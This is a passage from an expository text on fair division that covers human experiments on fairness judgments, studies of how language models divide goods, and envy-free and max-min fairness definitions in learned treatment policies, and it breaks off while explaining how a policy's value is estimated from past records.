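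The same thing happened with the airlines when Bertsimas and colleagues multiplied each flight's delay by its number of passengers. Two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the others, so each minute saved on their flights counted for more. The loss under max-min fairness rose from 8.5 to 31 percent for the day in 2005 and from 5.6 to 27 percent for the day in 2006. These losses are much closer to the upper bound of 53 percent that their formula gives for airlines that differ this much. The FAA would have to decide whether to count flights or passengers before it could calculate the loss from fairness.

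## Which divisions do people, and language models, judge fair?

The FAA's experience with delay schedules suggests that whether a planner can use a rule depends partly on whether the people it affects think it is fair. Experiments can measure what people think is fair, but they can't show which rule is right, because most people may favor an unjust division. Experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can show what a model does when nobody has told it which rule to follow, but they can't show which rule is right either.

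### Needs and tastes

In 1984 the economist Menahem Yaari and the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel asked applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith. In one version, both men want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith gets 50 milligrams from either fruit. Eighty-two percent of respondents gave Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith the rest, so that each got 800 milligrams.

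In another version, the same numbers describe how much the men like the fruit, measured by what they would pay for it. Only 28 percent now chose that division. The most popular answer, chosen by 35 percent, was to give Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, which produces the largest total.

The arithmetic is the same in both versions, so a rule that considers only utilities, such as max-min fairness or the utilitarian rule, must select the same division in both. The envy test can't explain the change either, because Smith likes 12 avocados as much as 12 grapefruit, so both divisions pass the test in both versions. The respondents apparently thought that people have a stronger claim to equal satisfaction of their needs than of their tastes, which is close to Dworkin's view. If so, a planner who records only how much each person values each good omits information that most people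 consider relevant.

### Equal utilities or a better minimum?

For *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly* (2007), Herreiner and Puppe gave 267 students at the University of Bonn a questionnaire with up to ten problems. The students saw what each good was worth to each person, and could give each good to anyone or throw it away. In most problems they acted as impartial arbiters and chose the division they thought fairest. Three of the problems show how the students weighed equality against everyone's gains.

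| Problem | Division | Utilities | Students who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, three goods | Throw one good away; no envy | 49, 48 | 70% |
| | Max-min | 49, 53 | 23% |
| Three people, six goods | Max-min; no envy | 52, 48, 51 | 50% |
| | Equal | 45, 45, 45 | 9% |
| Three people, four goods | Max-min; no envy | 48, 60, 52 | 28% |
| | Equal | 45, 45, 45 | 33% |

In the two-person problem, one minor good is worth 5 to each person. Max-min fairness gives it to the person whose share is worth 48, which leaves the other person no worse off. But the other person would then envy the recipient, and 70 percent of the students threw the good away. Critics of equality say this kind of levelling down has no merit.

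In the three-person problems, the students accepted a small amount of inequality more readily than a large one. In the six-good problem, the max-min division gives everyone more than the equal one and leaves a gap of only 4 between the highest and lowest utilities, and half the students chose it. In the four-good problem, the max-min division also gives everyone more, but the gap is 12, and more students chose equality. This fits an earlier proposal by Herreiner and Puppe that people start from an equal division and then accept changes that help everyone, provided these don't create too much inequality. But the six-good problem is also harder, with 4,096 ways to allocate or discard the goods rather than 256, so some students may have missed the equal division there.

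In another problem, two divisions both produce utilities of 40, 52 and 52, but only one is envy-free. The envy-free division got 28 percent of the choices, against 13 percent for the other. When avoiding envy conflicted with equality, though, people usually chose equality. In a problem with three goods and 5 units of money to distribute, 223 students divided the goods so that the utilities were 45, 40 and 45. Two thirds of them gave the money to the person with 40, which made everyone equal. Only 15 percent gave it to the third person, who envied the first.

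The students' written explanations mostly described a procedure, such as giving each person the good they value most, so some may never have compared the final utilities. In one problem, law students were more likely than economics students to choose an efficient, envy-free division over an equal one.

Choices about money separate max-min fairness from a dislike of inequality more cleanly. In an experiment that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published in 2002, people chose between getting 400 units each with a stranger and getting 400 while the stranger got 750. Leximin favors the second option, because it helps one person without lowering the minimum. Someone who dislikes inequality would choose the first. About two thirds chose the second.

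### Choosing a principle before knowing one's place

Rawls argued that people behind a veil of ignorance would put the worst-off first. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested this with groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland, and published the results in a 1992 book. Each group chose one of four principles for distributing income:

- make the lowest income as high as possible
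- make the average income as high as possible
- make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing a minimum
- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between rich and poor.

Participants did not know which income class they would be in, and the choice determined what they were paid. The groups talked for at least five minutes, and if they did not agree unanimously, a random draw decided their payments.

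Of 34 groups, 23 chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. Only one chose Rawls's principle, one chose the highest average alone, two chose to limit the gap, and seven reached no agreement.

How far these groups were from Rawls depends on the minimum. In the earlier example of workers and managers, a minimum of 12 permits large bonuses, which the difference principle rules out, but a minimum of 13 requires modest bonuses, as the difference principle does. The experiment is a weak test of his argument, which relies on the risk of an outcome that people could hardly accept. In the practice rounds, an income of $10,000 paid $1. The stakes were higher in the group decision, but a bad draw still cost a student only pocket money. The groups also had to agree unanimously, which may have favored a compromise.

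### An assistant that helps the worst-off

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, asked people to choose a principle for an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the answers of 2,101. Participants harvested trees in groups of four, from fields of unequal quality. The assistant could either help the people with the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

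Most of the people behind the veil told the assistant to help the worst-off, and they did so more often than people who knew which field was theirs. In the second study, with 776 usable answers, the odds of this choice were 2.6 times as high behind the veil, which would be enough to raise a share of 50 percent to 72 percent. Estimates ranged from 2.2 to 9.3 in the three other studies that found an effect.

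The participants then got a new field at random and chose again, this time knowing their position. Some people who had benefited from choosing to help the worst-off now had a good field and would lose by repeating their choice. In the second study, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil repeated it anyway, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their field. People who had chosen the largest harvest and would now lose by it rarely repeated that choice, whether or not they had been behind the veil.

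Weidinger and colleagues attribute the effect to concern for fairness more than to caution. In the first study, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice accounted for 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitude to risk accounted for only 6.5 percent. But people gave these explanations after choosing, so some may just have been describing the option they had picked.

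Two variations also complicate this explanation. In one, participants knew that the other three group members were computer programs, which have no claim to a fair harvest, yet the veil still made participants more likely to help the worst-off. In the other, the researchers showed the outcomes in charts but labelled the principles only "A" and "B", and found no significant effect of the veil. The description of the assistant as helping "the most disadvantaged" may therefore explain part of the veil's effect.

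The participants had only two options, so they couldn't choose the guaranteed minimum that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred. Weidinger and colleagues suggest offering it in future experiments.

### Language models behind the veil

Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) offered the wider choice, but to language models instead of people. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, they repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of AI agents that took turns speaking before they voted. They then varied the models and the language of the agents' role descriptions.

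| Principle | Students | AI agents, main run | Chinese models | US models | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Highest average | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Highest average with a guaranteed minimum | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 | 17 |
| Highest average with a limited gap | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Groups | 34 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 34 |

In the main run, the agents favored the same principle as the students, with less disagreement. But 14 of the 33 groups that used Chinese models chose Rawls's principle, compared with only one student group, and nearly half of the Spanish-language groups failed to agree. A match with people in one set-up is therefore weak evidence of a match in another. The models may also have learned the original results from their training text, since the book came out in 1992.

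### Language models dividing goods

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave the Bonn problems to four models released in 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3. Each model answered each problem 100 times.

The models rarely chose equality for its own sake. In the four-good problem, 33 percent of the students made everyone equal, while GPT-4o did so once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. In the problem with 5 units of money, 55 percent of all the students used the money to equalise utilities, compared with 8 percent of GPT-4o's answers, 2 percent of Gemini's and none of the others'. The models more often returned efficient or envy-free divisions. 51 percent of Claude's answers were envy-free, compared with 44 percent of the students'.

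The results changed greatly when Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a menu of divisions that people had often chosen and asked for the fairest. GPT-4o picked the equal division more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude picked it more than 70 percent of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still almost never picked it, and Gemini most often picked the division with the largest total.

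GPT-4o and Claude may therefore have failed to find equal divisions when they had to produce an answer themselves. In the four-good problem, only one of the 256 possible allocations gives everyone 45. The models described handing out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly, which rarely produces an equal division. Telling a model to act as someone who cares about minimising inequality didn't help much. Even GPT-4o then succeeded only about 17 percent of the time.

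Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on thousands of random problems, typically with 5 people and 15 goods. They asked the models to divide the goods "fairly" without defining the word. On average, the models reached 92 to 94 percent of the largest possible total utility. On a scale for envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), where 100 percent means that every allocation is EF1, GPT-4o scored 35 percent, Claude 36 percent and Gemini 17 percent. The Nash rule scores 100 percent on EF1 and reaches 86 percent of the largest total, so the models gave up most of the protection against envy for 6 to 8 percentage points of total utility.

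The wording of the task mattered less than its mathematical form. It made little difference whether the models were dividing objects among people, heirlooms among siblings or machines among teams. Listing everyone's values good by good, rather than person by person, slightly raised the total that Claude and Gemini achieved. Defining EF1 in the instructions improved the scores, but they still fell as some people's values became much larger than others'. When Cookson and colleagues presented EF1 as a puzzle that didn't mention fairness or dividing goods, GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores no longer fell as this gap grew, but Claude's still did.

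Cookson and colleagues think that patterns common to all three models may persist in later ones, because developers train them on largely the same text. Another possible explanation is that the models favoured total utility because it was easier to maximise. They were told to answer without writing out any reasoning, and maximising the total only requires giving each good to whoever values it most, whereas EF1 requires comparing whole bundles. If this is the reason, the tilt toward total utility may shrink in newer models, which are much better at such calculations.

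### Language models judging their own share

There is some evidence on newer models, but from a different task. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, asked models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, to judge a share that the models themselves had received, using questions that 150 people had already answered. In each question, four pirates divide ten items. In one, the respondent values the whole treasure at $236, receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73, and has to say whether this share is acceptable.

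People and models ranked the standards in the same order, with envy-free shares first, then proportional ones, then those that meet only a weaker standard such as EF1 or the maximin share. But the models distinguished between the standards much more sharply. People accepted shares of the weakest kind about half the time, while the most advanced models almost never accepted them and almost always accepted envy-free shares. GPT-5.6-Terra matched individual people's answers 61 percent of the time, while Phi-4, a much smaller model, matched them 67 percent of the time.

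People's answers depended heavily on the question. They called their share acceptable 73 percent of the time, but when offered a swap, they kept it only 31 percent of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra's rates differed little between the two questions, at 30 and 26 percent, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 25 to 46 percent.

Three models' written reasoning suggests that the question also determined which standard they applied. When a model was shown only its own share, it usually checked whether it had at least a quarter of the total value. When it could swap, it usually just compared payoffs, unless the division was envy-free.

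People made fewer than half of the swaps that would have benefited both sides, while every model made more than 80 percent. A substantial fraction of people also made swaps that helped someone else at their own expense, which most models never did.

Han and colleagues tried to make two smaller models answer more like people by training them on the human answers. One mostly learned to give the most common answer, and the other became much less accurate on the swap questions.

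These differences matter if people let models negotiate for them. A model that accepts only an envy-free share may turn down an offer its user would have taken, and when the goods are indivisible, an envy-free division may not exist.

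## What do the two principles become when a learned rule assigns treatments?

A learned rule uses a person's records to set her chance of treatment. She usually doesn't know anybody else's chance, and nobody asks what she would prefer. Researchers who want such rules to be fair have borrowed the terms "envy-free" and "max-min fair" from the theory of division. But they define the terms in several ways, and the same treatment can go to opposite groups of people depending on the definition.

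Suppose a clinic has two groups of patients of equal size and enough of a treatment for half of its patients. Without treatment, everyone in group one has a health score of 10 and everyone in group two has 6. Treatment adds 4 in group one and 2 in group two. The table compares four policies that use the whole supply.

| Policy | Share of group one who get treatment | Share of group two who get treatment | Average score, group one | Average score, group two | Average gain per patient |
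|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 1 | 0 | 14 | 6 | 2 |
| Same chance for everyone | 1/2 | 1/2 | 12 | 7 | 1.5 |
| Equal average gains | 1/3 | 2/3 | 11.33 | 7.33 | 1.33 |
| Highest possible minimum score | 0 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 |

### Preferring another person's chances

Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues (2018), in *Envy-Free Classification*, keep the classical meaning of envy-freeness. Their policy gives each person *x* a lottery *h*(*x*) over the possible outcomes, and it is envy-free if

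*u*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) ≥ *u*(*x*, *h*(*x*′)) for all people *x* and *x*′,

where *u*(*x*, ·) is *x*'s own expected utility from a lottery.

Everyone in the clinic benefits from treatment, so only policies that give all patients the same chance are envy-free, as with the lottery for doses. The best of these gives everyone an even chance, which lowers the average gain from 2 to 1.5. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that when there is one good and one bad outcome, as in loan decisions, envy-freeness requires the same probabilities for everyone, which they consider unreasonable. A bank would have to give all applicants the same chance of a loan, however likely they were to repay.

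The test is less rigid when treatment would harm some people. Those who would benefit must still have equal chances, but the clinic can exclude those whom treatment would harm, because they don't want it. If treatment harmed half of group two, the clinic could divide its supply among the other three quarters of its patients, giving each a 2/3 chance.

Envy-freeness is most informative when people want different things. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employment office with two programmes, where women gain more from vocational training and men gain more from computer courses. Suppose women find a job with probability 0.6 after vocational training and 0.5 after a computer course, and the figures are reversed for men. The office gets the most people into work by sending all the women to vocational training and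 all the men to computer courses. If people care only about finding a job, nobody wants to swap, so the policy is envy-free.

Bearth and colleagues point out that a decision maker may still call this unfair if she wants both sexes to have equal access to both programmes. Frauen and colleagues call such a requirement action fairness. It means that the policy must not use group membership, and a person's chance of each treatment must be statistically independent of the group. Sending half of each sex to each programme meets this requirement but lowers everyone's chance of a job to 0.55. In the clinic, by contrast, equal chances satisfy both standards.

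Balcan and colleagues have mostly advertising in mind. An advertisement doesn't run out when one more person sees it, so a website could avoid envy by showing all users their favorites. Conflict arises only because the website's owner has other aims. Suppose the owner earns most by showing Ann the first of three advertisements and Ben the second. Ann values the three at 0, 0.5 and 1, and Ben values only the second, so Ann envies Ben. But if the website shows Ann the third advertisement and Ben the first on one visit in three, chosen at random, Ann values her own lottery and Ben's equally, at 1/3, so she no longer envies him. The owner keeps the preferred assignment on the other two visits. Without lotteries the owner would have to give that assignment up, and Balcan and colleagues show that the difference between the losses with and without lotteries can be arbitrarily large.

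A policy also has to serve people who were not in the data. Balcan and colleagues therefore relax the definition to require only that, in a randomly drawn pair, the first person envies the second by more than β with probability at most α.

### When one person has a stronger claim

The clinic might think that patients who benefit more should have a better chance. Individual fairness, a standard Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, lets a planner take such differences into account. It requires *D*(π(*i*), π(*j*)) ≤ *d*(*i*, *j*) for every two people *i* and *j*, where *D* measures how different their lotteries are and *d* measures how different the people are in ways that matter for the decision. People who are alike in those ways must get similar lotteries, even if they want different things.

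Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, use a university career fair to show that both individual fairness and envy-freeness can be too strict. Three equally qualified students each have a different favorite employer. Individual fairness forbids giving each of them an interview with her favorite, because similar students would then get different outcomes. A fourth student has much lower grades and the same favorite as the first. If she gets no interview, she envies the first student, so envy-freeness also forbids this allocation, even when interviews are scarce.

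Their own standard allows both decisions. For every pair *i* and *j*, there must be some lottery *p* such that

*D*(*p*, π(*j*)) ≤ *d*(*i*, *j*), and *i* likes π(*i*) at least as much as *p*.

The planner may depart from individual fairness if *i* likes her lottery at least as much as some lottery *p* that would satisfy individual fairness. Every individually fair policy meets this standard, since *p* can be *i*'s own lottery, and so does every envy-free policy, since *p* can be *j*'s. If all the distances *d* are zero, the standard becomes envy-freeness.

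When there is a single treatment that everyone wants and *D* is the difference in probability, the condition means that *i*'s chance of getting it can be at most *d*(*i*, *j*) lower than *j*'s. If the distance between the clinic's two groups is 0.2, the clinic can treat 60 percent of group one and 40 percent of group two, which raises the average gain from 1.5 to 1.6. If the distance is 1, it can give all the treatments to group one.

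Someone therefore has to supply the distances, which largely determine the result. Balcan and colleagues think even approximating them credibly is unrealistic, because the right measure differs from task to task. Kim and colleagues reply that measures already exist in some fields, such as credit and insurance risk scores, and that a regulator could set others. But a credit score estimates whether a person will repay, not how strong their claim to a loan is.

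When people's tastes differ, taking account of them can greatly improve what people get. Suppose there are ten employers, each the favorite of a tenth of the students, and the university considers all students alike. Individual fairness then requires the same lottery for everyone, so on average only one student in ten gets her favorite. The preference-informed standard allows every student to get her favorite.

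Kim and colleagues also show that a website with its own aims can exploit the looser standard. Suppose every user likes only the first of three advertisements, but the website earns more by showing half of them the second and the other half the third. No user envies another, because they all value the second and third at zero. If the website had to treat everyone identically, its most profitable choice would be to show everyone the first.

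A simpler relaxation, which allows *i* to envy *j* by at most *d*(*i*, *j*), is too permissive. Suppose two people are at a distance of 0.5, and each values their own favorite at 1 and the other's favorite at 0.5. A planner could give each person the other's favorite, although a swap would help both. The preference-informed standard rules this out.

### Envy between groups

Laws against discrimination mostly concern groups, and so do most learned rules that aim at fairness. Balcan and colleagues describe a 2017 proposal by Zafar and others that requires each group to do at least as well under its own rule as it would under any other group's. They consider this fundamentally different from envy-freeness, because a rule can satisfy a group on average and still be plainly unfair to some of its members.

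*Fair Policy Targeting* (Viviano and Bradic, 2020) offers two definitions that work in a similar way. One measures the incentive to lie by comparing what members of a group gain from treatment with what they would gain if they reported belonging to the other group. When the clinic treats only group one, each patient in group two could gain 2 by lying about their group.

The other definition compares a person's outcome with the one she would have had if she had belonged to the other group. It counts characteristics as part of the bundle, so women's envy of men is the average outcome women would have with men's characteristics and chances of treatment, minus the average outcome they have now.

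Suppose 80 percent of men and 40 percent of women have work experience. A person's chance of finding a job is 0.2, plus 0.4 with experience and 0.2 with training, whatever their sex. If half of each sex gets training, women's probability of finding work is 0.46, and it would be 0.62 with men's experience. Women therefore envy men by 0.16, although everybody has the same chance of training. If all the women and none of the men get training, women's probability rises to 0.56. It would be 0.52 with men's experience and no training, so their envy disappears. The planner can thus use training to make up for experience, which she can't transfer.

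Viviano and Bradic can estimate this envy only if nothing influences both a person's group and their outcomes. They think this assumption is reasonable for sex or age, but it may fail for race, since a person's race depends on their parents, whose circumstances also affect the person's income.

To protect both groups, Viviano and Bradic add the two groups' envy in both definitions. This is a weakness, because negative envy in one group can cancel the other's envy. In the training example, men's advantage always equals women's disadvantage, so the sum is zero under every policy. In the clinic, if *p* is the share of group one that gets treatment and *q* the share of group two, group one's envy is 4(*q* − *p*) and group two's is 2(*p* − *q*). The sum, 2(*q* − *p*), is lowest when the clinic treats only group one, the policy under which group two's envy is highest. Minimising the larger of the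 two numbers would avoid this and again give the two groups equal chances of treatment.

### Equal averages under the name of envy-freeness

Frauen and colleagues call a policy π envy-free with tolerance α if

|*V*ₛ(π) − *V*ₛ′(π)| ≤ α for all groups *s* and *s*′,

where *V*ₛ(π) is the group value, the average outcome in group *s*. They cite Arnsperger's survey as their inspiration, and their appendix states the classical definition correctly. But nobody in their formula evaluates another person's share.

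In the clinic, a patient in group two applies the classical test by comparing her expected score, 6 + 2*q*, with 6 + 2*p*, the score she would expect with group one's chances. In the formula of Frauen and colleagues, the planner compares 6 + 2*q* with group one's expected score, 10 + 4*p*, which is equitability applied to group averages with some tolerance.

The standard may be impossible to meet. Treating only group two gives the smallest possible gap, 2, so no policy passes if α is below 2. Some policy always passes the classical test, because the clinic can give everyone the same chance of treatment. When α is above 2, the policy with the highest total treats a share (α − 2)/6 of group one.

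| Tolerance α | Policy with the highest total |
|---|---|
| 2 | Only group two gets treatment |
| 4 | Equal average gains |
| 5 | Same chance for everyone |
| 8 | Only group one gets treatment |

Despite its name, α limits the gap between the groups rather than how much envy the planner accepts, and that gap includes the 4 points that separated them before treatment. At the strictest tolerance, every patient in group one envies every patient in group two in the classical sense, because treatment would have raised the group-one patient's score by 4.

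Equitability also requires a common scale for the two groups. That may be reasonable for survival rates, but it is harder to justify in Frauen and colleagues' lending example, where the outcome is the lender's profit. There, an "envy-free" policy makes the average profit from male and female applicants nearly equal, regardless of how the loans affect the applicants.

Viviano and Bradic also compare groups, but they count only gains from treatment. They define the welfare of group *s* as the average of π(*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)), the chance of treatment times its benefit. One of their measures of unfairness is the absolute difference between the two groups' welfare. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*, a 2026 paper on environmental policy, uses the same kind of difference. In the clinic, eliminating this difference leads to shares of 1/3 and 2/3, while making the scores as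 equal as possible gives everything to group two.

Whether to compare whole outcomes or only gains from treatment depends on whether the health service is responsible for the difference between the groups before treatment. If group two is sicker because the service neglected it for years, the service has a reason to compare whole outcomes. If the difference comes from age, comparing gains seems more sensible. The formulas don't settle this, so a planner who picks one because of its name may not notice that she has also chosen what to compare.

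*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) proves that group fairness, which it bases on similar average utilities, rules out envy among people who differ only in a protected attribute such as sex or race. The clinic's patients also differ in how ill they are and how much they benefit, so the result doesn't apply to them.

### When max-min fairness changes nothing

For max-min fairness, Frauen and colleagues choose the policy that makes the lowest group value *V*ₛ(π) as high as possible. This is closer to the original idea, with groups in place of individuals. In the clinic, this policy gives the whole supply to group two, whose average rises to 8 while group one stays at 10. The average gain is 1, half of what the clinic could achieve.

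Applied to gains instead of outcomes, the same rule would lead to equal gains, 1.33 for each group.

Their Lemma 1 states that if the policy can be any function of a person's characteristics and group, some policy is both max-min fair and best for the total. To prove this, the planner finds the best policy for each group separately and combines them. Every group's average is then as high as it can be, so the lowest average and the overall average are too.

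The proof works only if nothing is scarce. If the clinic had enough for everyone, it would treat all its patients, for scores of 14 and 8, and the two goals would not conflict. When there is enough for only half, treating more of one group means treating fewer of the other. Frauen and colleagues conclude that max-min fairness is useful only in combination with action fairness. That is true in their setting, where supply is unlimited, but not when the treatment is scarce.

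Even without scarcity, max-min fairness needs leximin's tie-break, because the lowest average would still be 8 if the clinic treated everyone in group two and nobody in group one.

#### When the two notions coincide

Lemma 2 shows when max-min fairness and the equal-averages standard lead to the same policy. A simplified version of a student loan example from Frauen and colleagues illustrates this. The outcome is the later change in a student's salary, from −1 to 1, and half of each sex has high grades. A loan raises the outcome from 0 to 1 for men with high grades, but lowers it from 1 to −1 for women with high grades and from 1 to 0 for everyone with low grades.

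The best policy lends only to men with high grades, and the average outcome is then 1 for both sexes. Action fairness requires that men and women with the same grades have the same chance of a loan. Under this constraint, if students with high grades get a loan with probability *p* and the others get none, the average is 1 − *p* for women and (1 + *p*)/2 for men. Lending to all students with high grades gives the highest total, but the average is then 0 for women and 1 for men. Max-min fairness selects *p* = 1/3, where both averages are 2/3.

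The averages are equal because the planner can keep raising the lower one until they meet. At *p* = 1/2, women would average 0.5 and men 0.75. Lowering *p* slightly would help women and hurt men, but men would still be ahead, so the lowest average would rise. The lemma assumes that there are two groups, that the policy satisfies action fairness, and that the planner still has room for such a change. This means that for some type of person found in both groups, the planner can still move the chance of treatment in the direction that helps the worse-off group. Under these conditions, the max-min policy has equal averages, and the best action-fair policy with equal averages is max-min fair.

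Scarcity can also make the two principles coincide. If group two's score without treatment were 9 rather than 6, the clinic would raise the minimum as far as possible by treating 1/6 of group one and 5/6 of group two, which would bring both averages to 10.67. With a starting score of 6, group two can't catch up with group one even if it gets every treatment, so no further change in who is treated can help it.

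#### The worst-off without groups

A learned version of maximin doesn't require groups. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of methods for learning policies, describes a 2025 proposal by Fan, Qi and Xu to maximise the average outcome of the worst-off fraction of the population. When that fraction is the whole population, this is the utilitarian rule. As the fraction shrinks, the rule approaches Rawls's concern for the very worst-off.

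In the clinic, a planner who counts only the worst-off half of patients treats only group two, because those patients have the lowest scores whoever gets treatment. If she counts more than the worst-off three quarters, she treats only group one. At exactly three quarters the two policies tie, and any mixture of them is worse. Under the proposal, the planner doesn't have to decide which groups matter, but a small change in the fraction can move the entire supply from one group to the other.

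### Levelling down

Treating nobody also equalises gains, since both groups then gain zero, and it satisfies action fairness and the classical test. A planner who chooses the policy with the highest total among those that pass won't normally choose such a wasteful one, but requiring equality can still lead her to withhold treatment that would make nobody worse off.

Frauen and colleagues give an example of this themselves. A loan now helps everyone, and there is enough money for all applicants, 80 percent of whom are men. A loan raises women's outcome from −1 to 0, and men's from 0 to 1 if they have low grades or 2 if they have high grades. Max-min fairness lends to everyone, leaving women at 0 and men at 1.5 on average. With α = 0, the equal-averages standard lends to every woman and no man, leaving both groups at 0. Women gain nothing from this, and it creates envy in the ordinary sense,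 because each man would now prefer a woman's treatment to his own. If everyone got a loan, nobody would envy anybody, because all would have the same treatment.

This is the levelling-down objection in practice, and it applies beyond loans. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that many fairness measures for predictions reduce gaps by making the better-off groups, or all groups, worse off. It recommends minimum standards for every group instead of equal rates. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found the problem in a system Meta introduced under a legal settlement to even out which groups see certain advertisements. The system reduced the differences the settlement measures, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. The settlement didn't require Meta to keep the total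 number of views from falling.

One remedy is to forbid any group's average from falling below a baseline. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) requires that no group's expected error be higher under a fairer classifier than under the ordinary one. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equal utilities with a threshold for each group, to make levelling down impossible. This works well for predictions, because diagnosing one group more accurately needn't make another group's diagnoses worse.

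When treatments are scarce, the baseline determines which policies pass. If the baseline is the policy with the largest total, group one must keep its average of 14. That takes the clinic's whole supply, so no redistribution is possible. If the baseline is no treatment, group one needs an average of only 10, and every policy in the table passes.

### The fairest of the efficient policies

Viviano and Bradic address levelling down by putting efficiency first. Their planner considers only Pareto-efficient policies, with the two groups as the agents. Among these, she chooses the least unfair by whatever measure she prefers. They compare this to the medical principle of first doing no harm.

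Each efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the two groups' welfare. In the clinic, with a weight of 1/3 on group one and 2/3 on group two, a dose is worth the same in either group, so a policy is efficient exactly when it uses the whole supply. The planner doesn't have to defend these weights in advance, because they follow from her measure of unfairness. If she measures it by the gap in gains, she treats 1/3 of group one and 2/3 of group two. If she uses the gap in chances of treatment, she treats half of each group. Viviano and Bradic also allow a one-sided measure, the advantaged group's welfare minus the disadvantaged group's, which is lowest when she treats only group two.

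The method differs more from a strict equality requirement when supply is larger. Suppose each group has 100 patients and there are 160 doses. Strictly equal gains require treating all 100 patients in group two and 50 in group one, which gives each group an average gain of 2 and leaves 10 doses unused. Viviano and Bradic's planner gives those 10 doses to group one, raising its average gain to 2.4 without reducing group two's.

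Her policy can also be fairer than one that merely respects a limit. Suppose there is enough treatment for half the patients, and the law allows a gap of at most 1 between the groups' average gains. A planner who maximises the total gain within that limit treats half of each group, producing average gains of 2 and 1, the largest gap allowed. The fairest efficient policy goes further and makes the average gains equal.

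Efficiency in this sense concerns only group averages, so a policy can be efficient between the groups and still harm some members of both. Whether a policy is efficient also depends on which policies are available. Viviano and Bradic let the planner exclude some policies from the start, such as any that use sex, and then look for the fairest efficient policy among the rest.

#### The case for binding constraints

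Bearth and colleagues work in the opposite order. They fix the fairness requirement first and then look for the policy with the best outcomes, accepting that one group's average outcome may fall. Their requirement is action fairness, and one of their reasons is legal. The Swiss constitution, for instance, prohibits discrimination against certain groups. If equal treatment is a duty, a planner may not give it up for a higher average outcome.

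Viviano and Bradic warn that fairness constraints may leave both groups with less, and this happens in the first student loan example. Using sex to assign loans gave both men and women an average of 1. Under action fairness with max-min, both averages fall to 2/3, because the lender must treat women with high grades, whom a loan harms, like the men whom it helps.

Some egalitarians accept such losses. *Total lockdown and fairness towards the sufferer*, a reply to two critics of levelling down in health policy, argues that levelling down can express a commitment to people's equal moral worth, and that this commitment is important enough to outweigh some improvements in well-being. This is a stronger argument for limiting how a planner may treat individuals than for requiring equal averages. Someone who knows that her sex doesn't affect her chances has an assurance that matters to her, even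 if providing it makes the average worse. Refusing loans to men so that their salaries don't exceed women's gives women no such assurance.

Some of the conflict also disappears if the planner offers treatments instead of imposing them. In the first loan example, the lender could offer a loan to every student with high grades. If the women knew that a loan would lower their salaries, they would decline, the men would accept, and both averages would be 1. Everyone with the same grades would have the same options, which is Kolm's equal liberty. But this works only if there are enough loans for everyone who gets an offer, and if applicants can judge the benefit as well as the lender can.

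## How is a fair allocation rule learned from past decisions?

In the examples so far, the clinic and the lender knew how each person would do with and without treatment. A real planner has to estimate this from records of past decisions, and each record shows only one of the two outcomes. Simply comparing people who were treated with people who weren't can give the wrong answer, because past decision makers rarely chose whom to treat at random.

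Suppose a hospital has 100 patients, half severely ill and half mildly ill, and treatment adds 2 points to any patient's health score. Doctors treated 80 percent of the severely ill and 20 percent of the mildly ill.

| Patients | Number treated | Their average score | Number untreated | Their average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 40 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Mildly ill | 10 | 10 | 40 | 8 |
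| All | 50 | 5.2 | 50 | 6.8 |

The treated patients score 1.6 points lower than the untreated ones, although treatment helped every one of them.

Discrimination distorts records in a similar way. If a bank lent to most men but only to women with exceptional finances, the women who borrowed would have done very well, but we could infer little from them about the women it rejected. A rule trained to copy the bank's decisions would also reject most women. Policy learning tries to avoid this by estimating the outcomes a different rule would have produced.

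### Three estimates of a policy's value

Each group of similar people must include some who got the treatment and some who didn't, and past decision makers must not have acted on unrecorded factors that affect the outcome. The estimates also assume that a treatment works as well under a new policy as it did in the past, which can fail if, for example, a training course works less well once it is crowded.

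Suppose ten people have the same recorded characteristics, and each had a 0.2 chance of treatment. Two were treated and had outcomes of 9 and 7, and the other eight had an average outcome of 4.

An analyst can fit an outcome model, which predicts each person's outcome with and without treatment, and average the predictions under the treatment the policy would assign to each person. This works only if the model is right.

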